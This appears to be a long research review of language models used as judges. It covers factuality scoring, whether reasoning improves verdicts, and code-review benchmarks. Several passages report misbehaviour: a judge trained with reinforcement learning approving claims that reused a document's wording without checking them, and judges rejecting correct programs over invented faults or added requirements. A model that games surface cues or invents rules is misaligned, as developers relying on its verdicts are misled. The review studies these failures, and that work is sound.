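Suppose a biography says, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, which she shared with her husband." Fact-checking systems usually begin by splitting the text into separate claims. They then rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, so the last one becomes "Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie". Next, they look for evidence on each claim and decide whether the evidence supports it. Finally, they combine the verdicts into a score for the whole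 answer.

The method goes back to FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on biographies, using Wikipedia as the evidence. It measures factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. In *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues developed a version called SAFE, in which a language model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, drops irrelevant claims, and searches Google before judging whether the rest are supported.

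An answer with a single correct claim has perfect precision, so precision alone rewards saying very little. Wei, Yang and colleagues therefore add a measure of recall. If an answer has S supported and N unsupported claims, and a reader wants K supported ones, then

precision = S / (S + N), recall = min(S / K, 1), and F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

With K = 20, an answer with 16 supported and 4 unsupported claims has a precision and recall of 0.8, so its F1@K is also 0.8. The answer with one correct claim has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.05, and its F1@K is about 0.1.

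These scores depend on how finely the system splits the text. The sentence "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1904" has a precision of 0 if it counts as one false claim, but 67% if it is split into three claims (that she won a Nobel Prize, that it was in physics and that the year was 1904).

A score for the whole answer can also hide how reasoning affects the judge's accuracy. Suppose 80% of the claims are true, and a judge without reasoning accepts 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Its estimate of the answer's precision is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. With reasoning, it accepts 95% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, so its estimate is again 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%. Its balanced accuracy has risen from 80% to 92.5%, but researchers can see this only by comparing its verdict on each claim with a gold label.

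### Relevance, omissions and misleading truths

Even after correctly checking every claim in an answer, a reader must still use judgment to decide which facts matter. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe a model that answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise, but most of it was irrelevant to the question.

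The same is true of omissions. Most readers would object to a biography of Curie that left out her second Nobel Prize, but few would object if it left out the name of her school. Experts can make omissions checkable by listing in advance the facts that an answer must contain, but they still have to decide which facts to include.

A true claim can also mislead. Curie did share the 1903 prize with her husband, but half of it went to Henri Becquerel, whom the sentence leaves out. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested a more serious version of this problem with 84 false health claims that cite real studies but misrepresent them. When GPT-5 had the full study and brief instructions, it marked 32.5% of the claims as incorrect. More detailed fact-checking instructions raised that to 74.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 marked at most 44.6% as incorrect with either set of instructions.

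The detailed instructions may have shown GPT-5 what to look for, which would fit the checking account. But they may also have made it more likely to reject any claim, true or false. Every claim in the test is false, so a judge that rejected everything would score 100%. Ghafoor and colleagues rightly describe the figure as recall rather than accuracy.

### Memory, evidence and the answerer's reasoning

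A judge that works from memory sees only the question and the answer, and has to decide whether the answer is true. A judge with evidence also sees a document, and usually has to decide whether the document supports the claim, which is a different question if the document is wrong. In some studies, the judge sees the answering model's reasoning. This reasoning is not independent evidence, because the same model wrote both it and the answer. The judge may still give its verdict without reasoning first, so reading another model's reasoning does not make it a reasoning judge.

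The competing accounts make different predictions about how much reasoning helps when judges work from memory and when they have evidence. If judges mainly solve the task themselves, reasoning should help those working from memory whenever it helps them recall the right answer. It should help less when a document states the answer, unless the judge has to combine several passages or do a calculation.

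If reasoning helps mainly because judges use it to check criteria, it should help more when the judge has evidence. The judge can then find the relevant passage and compare each name, date and qualification with the claim. A judge working from memory has little to compare the claim with, although it can still notice that an answer contradicts itself.

The subject version of the training account predicts little gain in either condition, except for claims that involve calculation. The label account predicts the same true gain in both conditions, so any measured difference should disappear once researchers correct for wrong labels.

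### A small judge trained to give reasons

The largest reported gain from reasoning with evidence comes from *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026). The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on about 24,100 pairs of claims and documents. GPT-4o-mini had written a short rationale for each pair, and the model learned to produce the rationale before its verdict. The researchers trained a second copy on the same pairs to give only the verdict.

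The main test set, LLMAggreFact, has 29,300 items from nine collections of claims. SciFact contains scientific claims and was not part of this training. The table also includes two existing judges that give no reasons.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | LLMAggreFact | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained, direct verdict | 55.7 | – |
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained, told to reason step by step | 51.4 | – |
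| Gemma 3 1B, trained on verdicts only | 57.5 | 21.7 |
| ThinknCheck 1B, trained on rationales and verdicts | 78.1 | 64.7 |
| AlignScore, 355 million parameters | 70.4 | – |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 77.4 | 50.0 |

Taken at face value, the trained rationale adds 20.6 points, about as much as thinking added for Qwen3 judges on mathematics and code. Reasoning without that training made the small model worse, so prompting a model of this size to think is not enough to help it, though Rao and colleagues tried only one such prompt.

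Further training with reinforcement learning did not help either. When the researchers rewarded a trained model for correct verdicts in the right format, its balanced accuracy was 74.2%, below the 78.1% from rationales alone. The model started approving claims that reused the document's wording, without checking whether the document supported them.

Judgments with medium-length rationales were the most accurate. Those with short rationales leaned towards "supported", and those with very long rationales leaned towards "not supported". However, harder claims tend to get longer rationales, so the extra length may not have caused the errors.

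### Does the comparison isolate reasoning?

The gain of 20.6 points probably overstates the benefit of reasoning, because the model trained only on verdicts is a weak comparison. AlignScore has about a third as many parameters and gives no reasons, yet it scores 70.4%. MiniCheck, a larger judge that also gives no reasons, comes within a point of ThinknCheck. These judges had different training data, so neither is a proper control, but they show that a judge can do well on this test without writing out its reasoning.

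Unbalanced training data may explain part of the weakness. In their reinforcement learning runs, Rao and colleagues gave correct verdicts a weight of 0.6356 for supported claims and 2.3435 for unsupported ones to correct for the imbalance. If each weight is 1 / (2 × the class's share of claims), as is usual, 78.7% of the claims were supported and 21.3% were not. A model trained on one-word verdicts could then be right 79% of the time in training by labelling every claim as supported, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, not far below the verdict-only model's 57.5%.

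Its SciFact score of 21.7% is even stranger because it is far below chance. If all its outputs were valid verdicts, reversing them would give 78.3%, well above ThinknCheck's 64.7%. Rao and colleagues read the low score as confirmation that reasoning drives generalisation, but a fault in this model's training or output seems at least as likely an explanation.

A more general problem with comparing the two trained models is that a model learns far more from each rationale than from a single word, because the rationale shows which parts of the document GPT-4o-mini considered relevant. The gain may therefore come from richer training rather than from writing out reasons when judging. Rao and colleagues could have tested this by training a model on rationales and then asking it for immediate verdicts, or by placing the rationale after the verdict in training, but they did neither.

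Their arithmetic test helps show what the model learned. They turned school mathematics problems into short documents, each with one true and one false claim that the judge could check by calculation. ThinknCheck was right 52.2% of the time and the verdict-only model 49.4%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding about 1,000 scientific and arithmetic examples to the training data raised ThinknCheck's score to 61.0%.

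Reasoning helped the Qwen3 judges most in mathematics, whereas this judge gained a lot on ordinary text and almost nothing on arithmetic. A broad form of the training account fits both results, since each model gained most on the kind of problem it had practised reasoning about. The checking account can explain the gain on ordinary text, but it fits the arithmetic result only with the added assumption that a judge can't check a claim without the skill each step requires.

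### When the judge reads the answerer's reasoning

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed judges answers with and without the reasoning behind them. The researchers drew 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical, and had models answer them briefly. They then asked ten judges whether they were certain that each answer was correct. The judges wrote no reasoning of their own, so the experiment does not measure how much reasoning helps a judge.

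On Natural Questions, a set of simple factual questions, the Qwen3-8B model answered only 23.2% correctly. The table below shows how four judges graded its answers. Tu and colleagues report the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, and the balanced accuracy is calculated from those rates.

| Reasoning hidden → shown | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
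| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 58.2% → 33.2% | 67.4% → 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 74.0% → 74.0% | 79.2% → 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 63.4% → 76.2% | 73.2% → 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 75.8% → 84.0% | 80.9% → 74.2% |

The reasoning led Qwen3-8B to accept nearly every answer. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges use the reasoning more selectively and sometimes judge better because of it. This holds for DeepSeek-V3.1 on both measures. Claude mostly became stricter. It caught more wrong answers, but the share of correct answers it accepted fell from 91% to 56%. Its accuracy still rose because most of the answers were wrong.

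In one case, Qwen3-8B answered that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958, but the correct year was 1957. Its reasoning mentioned that some sources give 1957 for the first imports, then settled on 1958. A careful judge can treat such a passage as a sign that the answer may be wrong, but must still identify the correct year.

On grade-school mathematics, the distortion was in the opposite direction. Qwen3-8B had answered 94% of the questions correctly, and showing its reasoning raised its accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, but only because it then accepted 99% of the answers. It accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning, and its balanced accuracy fell from 68.1% to 56.6%.

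Strong judges were also vulnerable when a stronger model wrote the reasoning. On DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to Natural Questions, 46.4% of which were correct, Claude's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 55.8% and GPT-4o's from 88.0% to 51.6%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looked plausible even when its answer was wrong.

They also edited the reasoning to see what the judges were responding to. When they added four true but irrelevant sentences at the start, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, the share of answers GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. Putting the same sentences at the end reduced acceptance only to 39.2%. Making one of the sentences at the start false reduced it to 13.4%. None of these edits changed the answer or the argument for it, so the judge was relying heavily on how well the reasoning read.

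A judge that writes its own reasoning may face a similar risk if it invents a fact early and then builds on it. Tu and colleagues did not test this.

### Checking research reports against a list of facts

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected separate human verdicts on the criteria for much longer texts. Each item in its benchmark, RuVerBench, pairs one output with one criterion, and the judge decides whether the output satisfies it. Of the 2,458 items, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (the chunks in which models process text), and 843 concern records of coding agents at work, which include every tool call and failed attempt and average 49,400 tokens.

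Two groups of people labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers then rechecked the disagreements. They had already removed criteria that depended on subjective preferences or missing information, so the benchmark compares different kinds of checkable criteria and does not test judgments of taste.

The criteria for the reports cover format, numbers, logic and facts. Seventeen of the 18 judges had higher balanced accuracy on format than on facts, with an average lead of 5.0 points. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, was close to chance on everything. The format and facts criteria apply to the same set of reports, so the topic of the writing probably doesn't explain the gap.

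| Balanced accuracy on reports (%) | Format | Numbers | Logic | Facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.6 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.1 | 93.3 | 86.4 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.9 | 85.9 | 82.1 | 82.3 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

For "facts", the prompt instructs the judge to decide whether the report covers the criterion, not whether the criterion is true. If the criterion is that a report should state that a trial enrolled 400 patients, the judge looks for that statement. It doesn't need to know anything about the trial, and if 400 were the wrong number, a report that repeated it would still pass. The benchmark therefore measures how well judges find and compare information in a supplied text.

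Peng and colleagues did not test the same judge with and without reasoning. They switched reasoning on for 17 judges, often at the highest setting, and the only judge without it was Llama 3.1 8B. Comparing Llama with Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning judge of similar size that scored 88.1% on the reports, cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because Llama dates from 2024 and the models differ in much else. The results show that reasoning judges still find facts harder to judge than format, but not whether reasoning narrowed or widened that gap.

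The best AI judges are about as accurate as the people who labelled the data. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7% on the reports, compared with an average of 94.5% for the two human groups. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4%, against a human average of 90.5%. The two human groups differed, particularly on coding, where the hired annotators scored 94.8% and the researchers' own group 86.2%. The comparison favours the humans, because any mistake both groups made became the gold label.

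The researchers found two common errors when they read the judges' explanations. Sometimes a judge accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, and sometimes it added requirements that the criterion did not contain, such as a specific wording. The second error resembles the cases in which Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning introduced irrelevant considerations, but without a matched judge that did not reason, we can't tell whether reasoning caused the error here.

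Different judges also made different mistakes. Between pairs of the three judges, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, errors on the reports overlapped by only 16.1% on average. This limits how many errors wrong labels could explain, because if a label is wrong and two good judges both assess the item correctly, both are marked wrong and the item counts as a shared error. The three judges erred on roughly 7% of the items. If the overlap is the number of shared errors divided by the number of items that either judge got wrong, a pair shared errors on only about 2% of the items.

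The judging setup affected scores most on the coding records. On a fifth of the benchmark, a stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Giving a judge four or five criteria at once lowered every tested model's coding score, often by more than ten points, but had small and mixed effects on scores for the reports. Judges seem to struggle most when they have to search a very long record for several things at once. Differences this large are a reason to keep the prompt and the number of criteria fixed in any test of reasoning.

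### Does reasoning help with facts or with evidence?

The Factuality part of RewardBench 2 is closer to a test of judging from memory, because the judge gets no evidence. Each of the 475 items has one accurate response and three with errors. Malik and colleagues report scores for different models but don't compare the same model with reasoning on and off. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, scored 89.8% on mathematics and 75.5% on factuality. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that only outputs a score did better on factuality (84.6%) than on mathematics (77.6%).

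These results fit the view that reasoning helps less with facts than with mathematics. But the small Skywork model is unlikely to know more facts than Gemini, so scores on this test probably depend on something besides knowledge. Some of the wrong responses came from models that the researchers had told to insert subtle errors, and those responses may differ from honest ones in other ways. Land and Bikel found that about a tenth of the labels are suspect.

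Better evidence about memory comes from models that answer questions themselves. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning lets models recall facts they almost never produce without it, even for simple questions that don't require step-by-step reasoning. The paper attributes this partly to the extra computation, regardless of the content of the reasoning, and partly to the model recalling related facts that help it retrieve the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise concludes that thinking mainly helps models retrieve facts they already store.

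The solving account should therefore predict that thinking can help with a fact that the judge has learned but cannot immediately retrieve. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) also found that turning on thinking made most models more accurate on factual questions, especially when they had to combine several facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more wrong answers with thinking on, partly because it had declined to answer over 58% of the questions with thinking off.

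When a model's recall improves, its accuracy as a judge should rise by only about half as much, as in the latent-solver model with many possible answers. A judge that cannot recall a fact can still guess correctly half the time when choosing between a right and a wrong answer, so raising recall from 40% to 50% raises its accuracy only from 70% to 75%. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found such limited gains on knowledge questions, although recall cannot explain the cases in which reasoning made judges worse.

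Current training may not teach models to use reasoning for recall as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models and found that telling them to think step by step improved their recall, but not their mathematics. gpt-oss-20b improved by 1.1 points on one set of factual questions and 1.3 on another. The paper suggests that the models already reason well in mathematics because they were trained on it, as we would expect from the training account.

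Reasoning models can make more factual errors in their writing than ordinary models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared long answers and found that two reasoning models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had error rates 10 and 13 points higher than their ordinary counterparts. The researchers suspect that the models were trained on mathematics and code without enough attention to factual accuracy. But writing correct facts is a different task from judging them, so these figures don't show how well the same models would judge.

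The most direct comparison is discouraging. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude models and one Qwen model evaluated sources with thinking on and off. Some sources contained impossible statistics. In both modes, every model treated these sources almost exactly like those with valid statistics, with a difference of no more than 0.03 on the paper's scale. The models did respond to how methodical a source sounded.

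If reasoning helped simply by letting judges check claims, the models should have done better, since a model can often spot an impossible statistic by calculation. But they were weighing sources against each other and may never have tried to verify the numbers. Reasoning allows a judge to check a figure but doesn't ensure that it will. GPT-5 also detected misrepresented studies much better when given detailed instructions, which suggests that judges need to know what to look for.

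On present evidence, reasoning probably helps judges recall facts, though modestly. It may also help them use evidence, but the one large gain, from ThinknCheck, comes from a poor comparison. A better test would give the same judge the same claims with and without a document, and switch reasoning on and off in each case. A clearly larger gain with the document would favour checking over solving as the explanation, provided the judge did not already score close to 100% with it.

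## Judging code for correctness and for quality

A program can pass its tests and follow every formatting rule but still be very hard to maintain. A judge can assess all three on the same code, but only the tests and formatting rules give it something definite to check. Code review can therefore test whether reasoning improves every kind of verdict on a program, as the training account predicts, or brings much larger gains on the checkable criteria, as the checking account predicts.

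### The criteria in a code review

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that counts the digits in a whole number. One solution repeatedly drops the last digit until the number reaches 0, and counts the steps. It returns 5 for 12345 and would pass most tests. But it returns 0 for the number 0, which has one digit, so a reviewer could reasonably say it doesn't do what the programmer asked.

| Criterion | What can settle it |
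|---|---|
| Passing the tests | Running them |
| Meeting the stated requirement | More tests and a close reading, unless the request is ambiguous |
| Security | A working attack proves a weakness, but no test proves that there are none |
| Style rules | A linter, which is a program that checks conventions such as line length and naming |
| Maintainability | Experienced readers, with measures of complexity as a rough guide |
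| Fit with the project | The people who maintain it |

Some checkable criteria are hard to judge. A judge that cannot run a program has to predict the test results by reading the code, which is much harder than spotting a line that is too long. If reasoning adds little to verdicts on style rules, the judge may have had no trouble with them without it. Judging whether code fits the project is also difficult, because the judge may have to read a lot of other code. In RuVerBench, the best judges did worse on the long coding records than on research reports.

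### Thinking judges and working code

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of responses to competitive programming problems. One response in each pair passed every test and the other failed at least one. The judge had to pick the correct response without running the code. Guessing would score 50%.

The benchmark has three tasks. In code generation, the judge chooses between two programs. In code repair, it also sees a faulty program with its error message and chooses between two attempts to fix it. In the unit test task, it sees two test cases, each with an input and an expected output, and must choose the one whose expected output is right. The table averages the published results separately for the judges that Jiang and colleagues class as "thinking" (reasoning) models and for the other judges.

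| Average accuracy (%) | Code generation | Code repair | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 non-thinking judges | 56.8 | 57.7 | 52.8 |
| 17 thinking judges | 71.7 | 73.1 | 66.9 |

Every thinking judge had a higher average score across the three tasks than every non-thinking one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 82.1%. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6%, while two 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically as judges each scored about 56%.

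However, Jiang and colleagues compare different models rather than one model with reasoning on and off, and many of the thinking models are newer. The closest match is between two 32-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had extra training on code, averaged 57.2%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen averaged 67.7%. This 10.5-point difference is probably closer to the effect of reasoning than the 14 to 16 points in the table.

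In the unit test task, the judge sees no program, so it has to solve the problem by working out what the output should be. The thinking judges lead by about as much here as they do on programs, so better solving could explain much of their advantage. The prompt for general-purpose models also encouraged solving, since it included an instruction to write a reference answer first. But better solving probably doesn't explain all of their lead on programs, because a judge with a working solution can still fail to recognise a different one that also works, as the older judges did on JudgeBench.

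Jiang and colleagues defined a pair's difficulty by how many of the best-performing judges got it right, and those judges were all thinking models. The hard pairs are therefore largely the ones that thinking models get wrong. On easy code generation pairs, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B beat Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by 95.2% to 76.4%, but on hard pairs it lost by 36.6% to 41.8%. Given how difficulty was defined, this reversal isn't good evidence that reasoning helps only with easy code.

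### One starting model, three kinds of training

Four of the judges allow a more direct look at the training account. One is R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and the other three are versions of it that their developers trained further in different ways.

| Accuracy (%) | Code generation | Code repair | Unit tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.15 | 69.03 | 60.95 | 64.71 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B: mathematics, then code | 72.90 | 74.16 | 74.76 | 73.94 |
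| DeepCoder-14B: code | 65.93 | 68.47 | 63.51 | 65.97 |
| RM-R1-14B: judging | 65.48 | 67.79 | 55.95 | 63.07 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code made AceReason-Nemotron 9 points more accurate at judging code, although none of that training involved judging. This supports the idea that practice in these subjects carries over to judging them. The gain was largest on unit tests, where the judge has to solve the problem, so the training may have helped by making the model better at solving problems.

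RM-R1 was trained to do something closer to checking, writing its own criteria for each pair of responses and evaluating the responses against them. Yet it judged code slightly less accurately than the model it was trained from. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training data for judges contains too little code and too much about general preferences. This mildly favours the explanation based on training over the one based on checking.

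DeepCoder complicates this, because its training on code alone added barely a point. The three models also differ in the amount and quality of their training, not just its subject. Most importantly, every pair in the benchmark tests correctness, so these results cannot show whether AceReason-Nemotron also became a better judge of readability, as the subject version of the training account predicts.

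### Order, comments and single scores

Swapping the order of the two responses changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B, both thinking judges, favoured the second response on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B was more accurate in code generation when the correct response came first, but more accurate in code repair when it came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Long reasoning evidently doesn't remove this bias, even when the criterion is correctness, which has a definite answer.

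Jiang and colleagues average the results from both orders of the two responses, which is more lenient than JudgeBench's rule of counting contradictory verdicts as an error. A judge that always picked the first response would score 50% with averaging and 0% under JudgeBench's rule.

Judges also responded to text that has no effect on whether a program works. Across 12 judges, removing the comments from the code lowered average accuracy on code generation from 70.3% to 69.3%, while including the explanation around the code raised it to 71.4%. The effects are small, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse with the explanation. Comments may help a judge understand the code, but clear presentation could also make a faulty program look correct, in which case the judge's verdict on correctness would partly reflect readability.

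A code review usually assesses one program rather than choosing between two. When Jiang and colleagues had thinking judges score each program separately from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs ended in a tie. Qwen3-14B ranked 45.5% of the pairs correctly and 7.6% wrongly, and tied on the rest. Splitting the ties evenly would give it 68.9%, only 3.5 points below the 72.4% it reached by comparing the programs directly. Most of the apparent drop in accuracy therefore came from the coarse scale.

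### When judges have to explain a verdict

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, showed five judges one program at a time and asked whether it met a written requirement. They used more than 700 tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. They also used three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for a corrected program as well.

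A false positive here means accepting a buggy program, and a false negative means rejecting a correct one. The table gives results for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. Each cell shows the rates for the verdict alone, then with an explanation, then with an explanation and a fix.

| Error rate (%) | HumanEval, false positives | HumanEval, false negatives | MBPP, false positives | MBPP, false negatives |
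|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 26.2 → 58.5 → 73.2 | 3.7 → 0.0 → near 0 | 35.9 → 74.1 → 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4 → 1.2 → 0.6 | 26.2 → 34.1 → 36.0 | 6.6 → 6.9 → 5.4 | 58.5 → 55.7 → 62.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5 → 7.3 → 5.5 | 25.6 → 23.2 → 34.1 | 10.3 → 11.1 → 7.7 | 34.7 → 35.1 → 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1 → 6.7 → 6.1 | 57.3 → 86.6 → 84.1 | 3.6 → 0.4 → 1.9 | 74.7 → 91.9 → 88.2 |
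| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7 → 14.6 → 4.9 | 35.9 → 31.1 → 48.8 | 5.3 → 7.1 → 4.3 | 60.9 → 47.8 → 74.3 |

Asking for an explanation more than doubled the share of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected, but Mistral rejected fewer correct programs when asked to explain its verdict. When the prompt also asked for a fix, all five judges rejected more correct programs in both sets than when it asked only for a verdict.

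The prompts in these experiments asked for the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation came too late to inform the verdict. The verdict changed because of the instruction to explain or repair the code afterwards. Trained reasoning comes before the verdict, so these results don't show that reasoning harms judges.

Most of the change also seems to be in how strict the judges were, not in how well they could tell good code from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, separates the two with a measure called d′:

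d′ = z(share of correct programs accepted) − z(share of buggy programs accepted).

Here z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A judge that becomes stricter accepts fewer correct programs and fewer incorrect ones, which can leave d′ unchanged. On MBPP, Claude's d′ is 1.29 with the verdict alone, 1.34 with an explanation, and 1.29 with both an explanation and a fix. Gemini's values for the same three conditions are 1.66, 1.60 and 1.69.

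When GPT-4o had to explain its verdicts on HumanEval, it accepted none of the 164 buggy programs, but its balanced accuracy fell from 85.7% to 70.7%. Its d′ was 2.6 without explanations and can't be calculated when it accepts no buggy programs. If d′ had stayed at 2.6, we would expect GPT-4o to accept fewer than one buggy program, so it may have told the programs apart as well as before. Balanced accuracy can therefore fall just because a judge has become too strict. Studies of reasoning judges should report both error rates so that readers don't mistake a change in strictness for a change in skill.

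### Invented faults

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs. Nearly half claimed a logic error, often without an example that would show it. Another 14.1% added a requirement that was not in the description, 13.2% claimed an error at a boundary, and 11.7% misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so the judges were mostly reporting functional faults that did not exist rather than penalizing poor code quality. The added requirements are what we would expect under the checking account when a judge has to choose its own criteria.

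Some of these rejections may be label errors. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a reference program may follow only one of several reasonable readings of a requirement. If the digit counter above were the reference, a judge could reasonably reject it for returning 0 for the number 0, but the rejection would count as an error under the label.

A correct verdict can also come with a faulty explanation. In one buggy program from the study, which counts digits, the loop stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The judge rejected the program and explained that it would return wrong counts for 12345 and 11223305. That is true for 12345, but if the loop drops one digit at a time, 11223305 never becomes 12, so the loop never ends and the function returns nothing. Jin and Chen still count the symptom as correctly identified. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's explanations matched the recorded symptom for 98.2%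 of the buggy programs it correctly rejected, but the type of bug for only 59.1%. A check written out in an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the judge reached its verdict by checking.

### The missing comparison on quality

To distinguish the training account from the checking account, researchers would need to switch reasoning on and off in one judge and compare its verdicts with human ratings of maintainability, readability or review comments. Such a study is hard to find and may not exist yet, although researchers are interested in judging code. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of judges in software engineering, 27 of which dealt with generated code.

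The available work on readability provides little evidence on whether reasoning helps models judge it. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) compares language models' readability scores with the findings of SonarQube, a program that reports problems in code. It deliberately excludes reasoning models, and SonarQube is no substitute for human readers. *Back to the Future* (2026) reports that language models' agreement with human readability ratings varies, but this doesn't show much about what reasoning would add.

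*Themis* (2026) comes closer to the right set of criteria. Its benchmark contains pairs of programs in eight languages and covers correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability together. It could show whether reasoning helps more with some of these criteria than with others. However, it combines 13 datasets, and the pairs for different criteria come from different datasets, so a smaller gain on readability might reflect the programs in those pairs rather than the criterion itself. The cleanest design would judge the same programs on every criterion.

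### Working code that maintainers reject

Evidence about judges is scarce, but there is good evidence that correctness and quality are different criteria in practice. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported an experiment in which four maintainers of well-known open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests, or proposed code changes. Five AI models had written them for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores solutions with automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

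METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI changes by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%.

The reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project, and failure to fix the original problem. The last is a matter of correctness, so the disagreement between test results and maintainers' decisions is partly due to incomplete tests rather than taste.

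METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 describes an earlier experiment and breaks the failures down by criterion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its solutions and found none ready to merge.

| Solutions with this problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
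|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar rules | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Four solutions are far too few for precise comparisons, but the other problems were common whether or not the code worked. The researchers estimated that even the working solutions needed 26 minutes of repair on average. Formatting is about as checkable as a criterion can be, yet three of the four working programs had problems with it. Comparing only "works" with "readable" would therefore confuse checkability with correctness. Style rules are a useful third case because they are checkable but have little to do with whether the code works.

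### What static analysis can and cannot measure

In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) used automated tools that check code without running it to examine 65,663 Python programs written by 73 models. The programs solve problems from LiveCodeBench, which also supplied the problems for CodeJudgeBench. Programs that passed the tests had somewhat better maintainability scores on average, but quality still varied greatly among working programs. For correct solutions to hard problems, the tools gave 0.6 warnings per program by Claude Opus 4 with thinking and 44 per program by OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, another reasoning model.

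Longer programs tend to have more issues. Working programs by Qwen3-235B-A22B averaged 5.2 issues on easy problems and 13.9 on hard ones, but issues per 100 lines of code were lower on hard problems (33.8) than on easy ones (45.7). Huang and colleagues rightly treat these measures as a profile of the code, not a ranking of its quality.

One of the most common measures, the maintainability index, shows why. In the version that Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) use in *PreMaQ*, it is

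MI = 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L) / 171,

with negative values set to 0. V measures the number and variety of symbols in the program, C counts the independent paths through it, and L is the number of lines. Doubling the number of lines costs 6.6 points even if nothing else changes, whereas an additional path costs only about 0.13. Replacing every helpful variable name with a meaningless one would leave the score unchanged, although almost any reviewer would object. A judge could learn to predict this index very well without learning much about what maintainers want.

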